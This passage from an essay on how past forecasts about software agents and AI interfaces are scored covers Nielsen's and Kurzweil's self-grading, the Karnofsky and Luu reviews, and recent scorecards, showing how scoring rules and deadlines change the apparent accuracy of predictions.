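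Another partial exception is Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist who expected ordinary users to do their own programming. In his 1993 article on interfaces without commands, users would program by example or by drawing patterns of pixels before and after a change. Nielsen (2026), in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, gives himself half credit because people without training now create programs by describing them in English. By the standard applied to Maes and White, his prediction counts as *another route*. Even Nielsen did not foresee that professional programmers would be the first to delegate so much of their work.

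The half credit is one of 23 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, that Nielsen gave to predictions from that article and from one he wrote with Don Gentner in 1996. The average was 71%. The prediction that people would use language to describe what they want scored 95%. The prediction that they would be willing to spend years learning a more expressive interface scored 25%, since people need almost no training to use chatbots.

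Nielsen deducted nothing for lateness, reasoning that the delay affected nearly every prediction. The 1993 article had expected the new kind of interface to reach "everybody" in a computer generation that began in 1996. Instead, the web arrived, followed by the touchscreen, and people went on clicking and tapping commands for another 27 years. Nielsen also found that both articles had the mechanism wrong. They assumed that people would first have to label information in standard formats, as the Semantic Web also assumed, and neither mentioned machine learning. If timing and route were scored as well, many of his best results would be rated *late* or *another route*. He acknowledges the conflict of interest in marking his own work and invites readers to regrade it.

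### The same forecasts with different scores

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-known example of a forecaster grading his own predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated about 42% of the statements true or weakly true.

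Two essays from 2022 came to opposite conclusions about futurists' records. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether past forecasts were too poor for anyone to take long-range forecasting seriously. He commissioned a review of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did well, Clarke was in between and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky thought the overall record seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that every one he examined had a poor record. He also thought many of the grades in Karnofsky's review were too generous.

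The two men graded different people by different standards, so their results contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Luu did find some forecasters with good records, who tended to know their subjects in detail, but he had picked them from memory. Neither essay gives a general success rate to apply to a new claim about agents.

Recent scorecards are just as sensitive to the scoring rules. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the 15 numerical predictions in *AI 2027* by category, because seven of them concerned computing power and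 would have dominated a simple average. A simple average would have produced a much higher figure.

| Forecasts | Lower score | Higher score | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | 42% | 86% | Volunteers or Kurzweil as the judge |
| State of AI Report's ten from 2025 | 20% | 45% | Half credit for partial hits |
| *Situational Awareness* | 38% | 75% | Whether undecided predictions count |
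| *AI 2027*'s numbers for 2025 (pace relative to the scenario) | 58% | 84% | Averaging by category or by prediction |

A strict deadline also turns some good forecasts into misses. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The prediction was graded a miss the next year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The State of AI Report defends its one-year limit, which is reasonable for forecasts that people may act on. A separate verdict for lateness records both that the forecaster foresaw the event and that anyone who relied on the date would have been misled.

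### "Agents always come late" as a rule

A forecaster who used the 1990s record in January 2025 to bet against every claim about agents would have won the bets against hotel bookings and agent-made purchases. Within a year, the forecaster would have lost the bets against coding agents and most bets that test scores would stay low.

The rule misjudged capability because the main obstacle of the 1990s had gone. Programs then could not make sense of material written for people, and by 2024 language models could. Shopping agents still faced other obstacles. Shops could refuse them, buyers hesitated to trust them with money, and nobody had settled who pays for a mistake. A forecaster who knew why each old prediction had failed could have told these cases apart, though with less confidence than seems justified in hindsight. GPT-4 failed nearly every trip in the TravelPlanner test in 2024, which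 could easily have looked like the start of another long delay.

The successes of the 1990s and 2000s were a better guide than the failures. Trading programs had spread in advertising and securities, where firms could check the results quickly and earn enough to pay for the software. Programming resembles those markets more than booking a holiday does.

The rule also doesn't specify how late agents will be. The assistant that Maes expected by 1997 took more than 25 years to become an ordinary product. Todd found that a much smaller correction would have worked well for AI company leaders' forecasts since early 2025, because what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.
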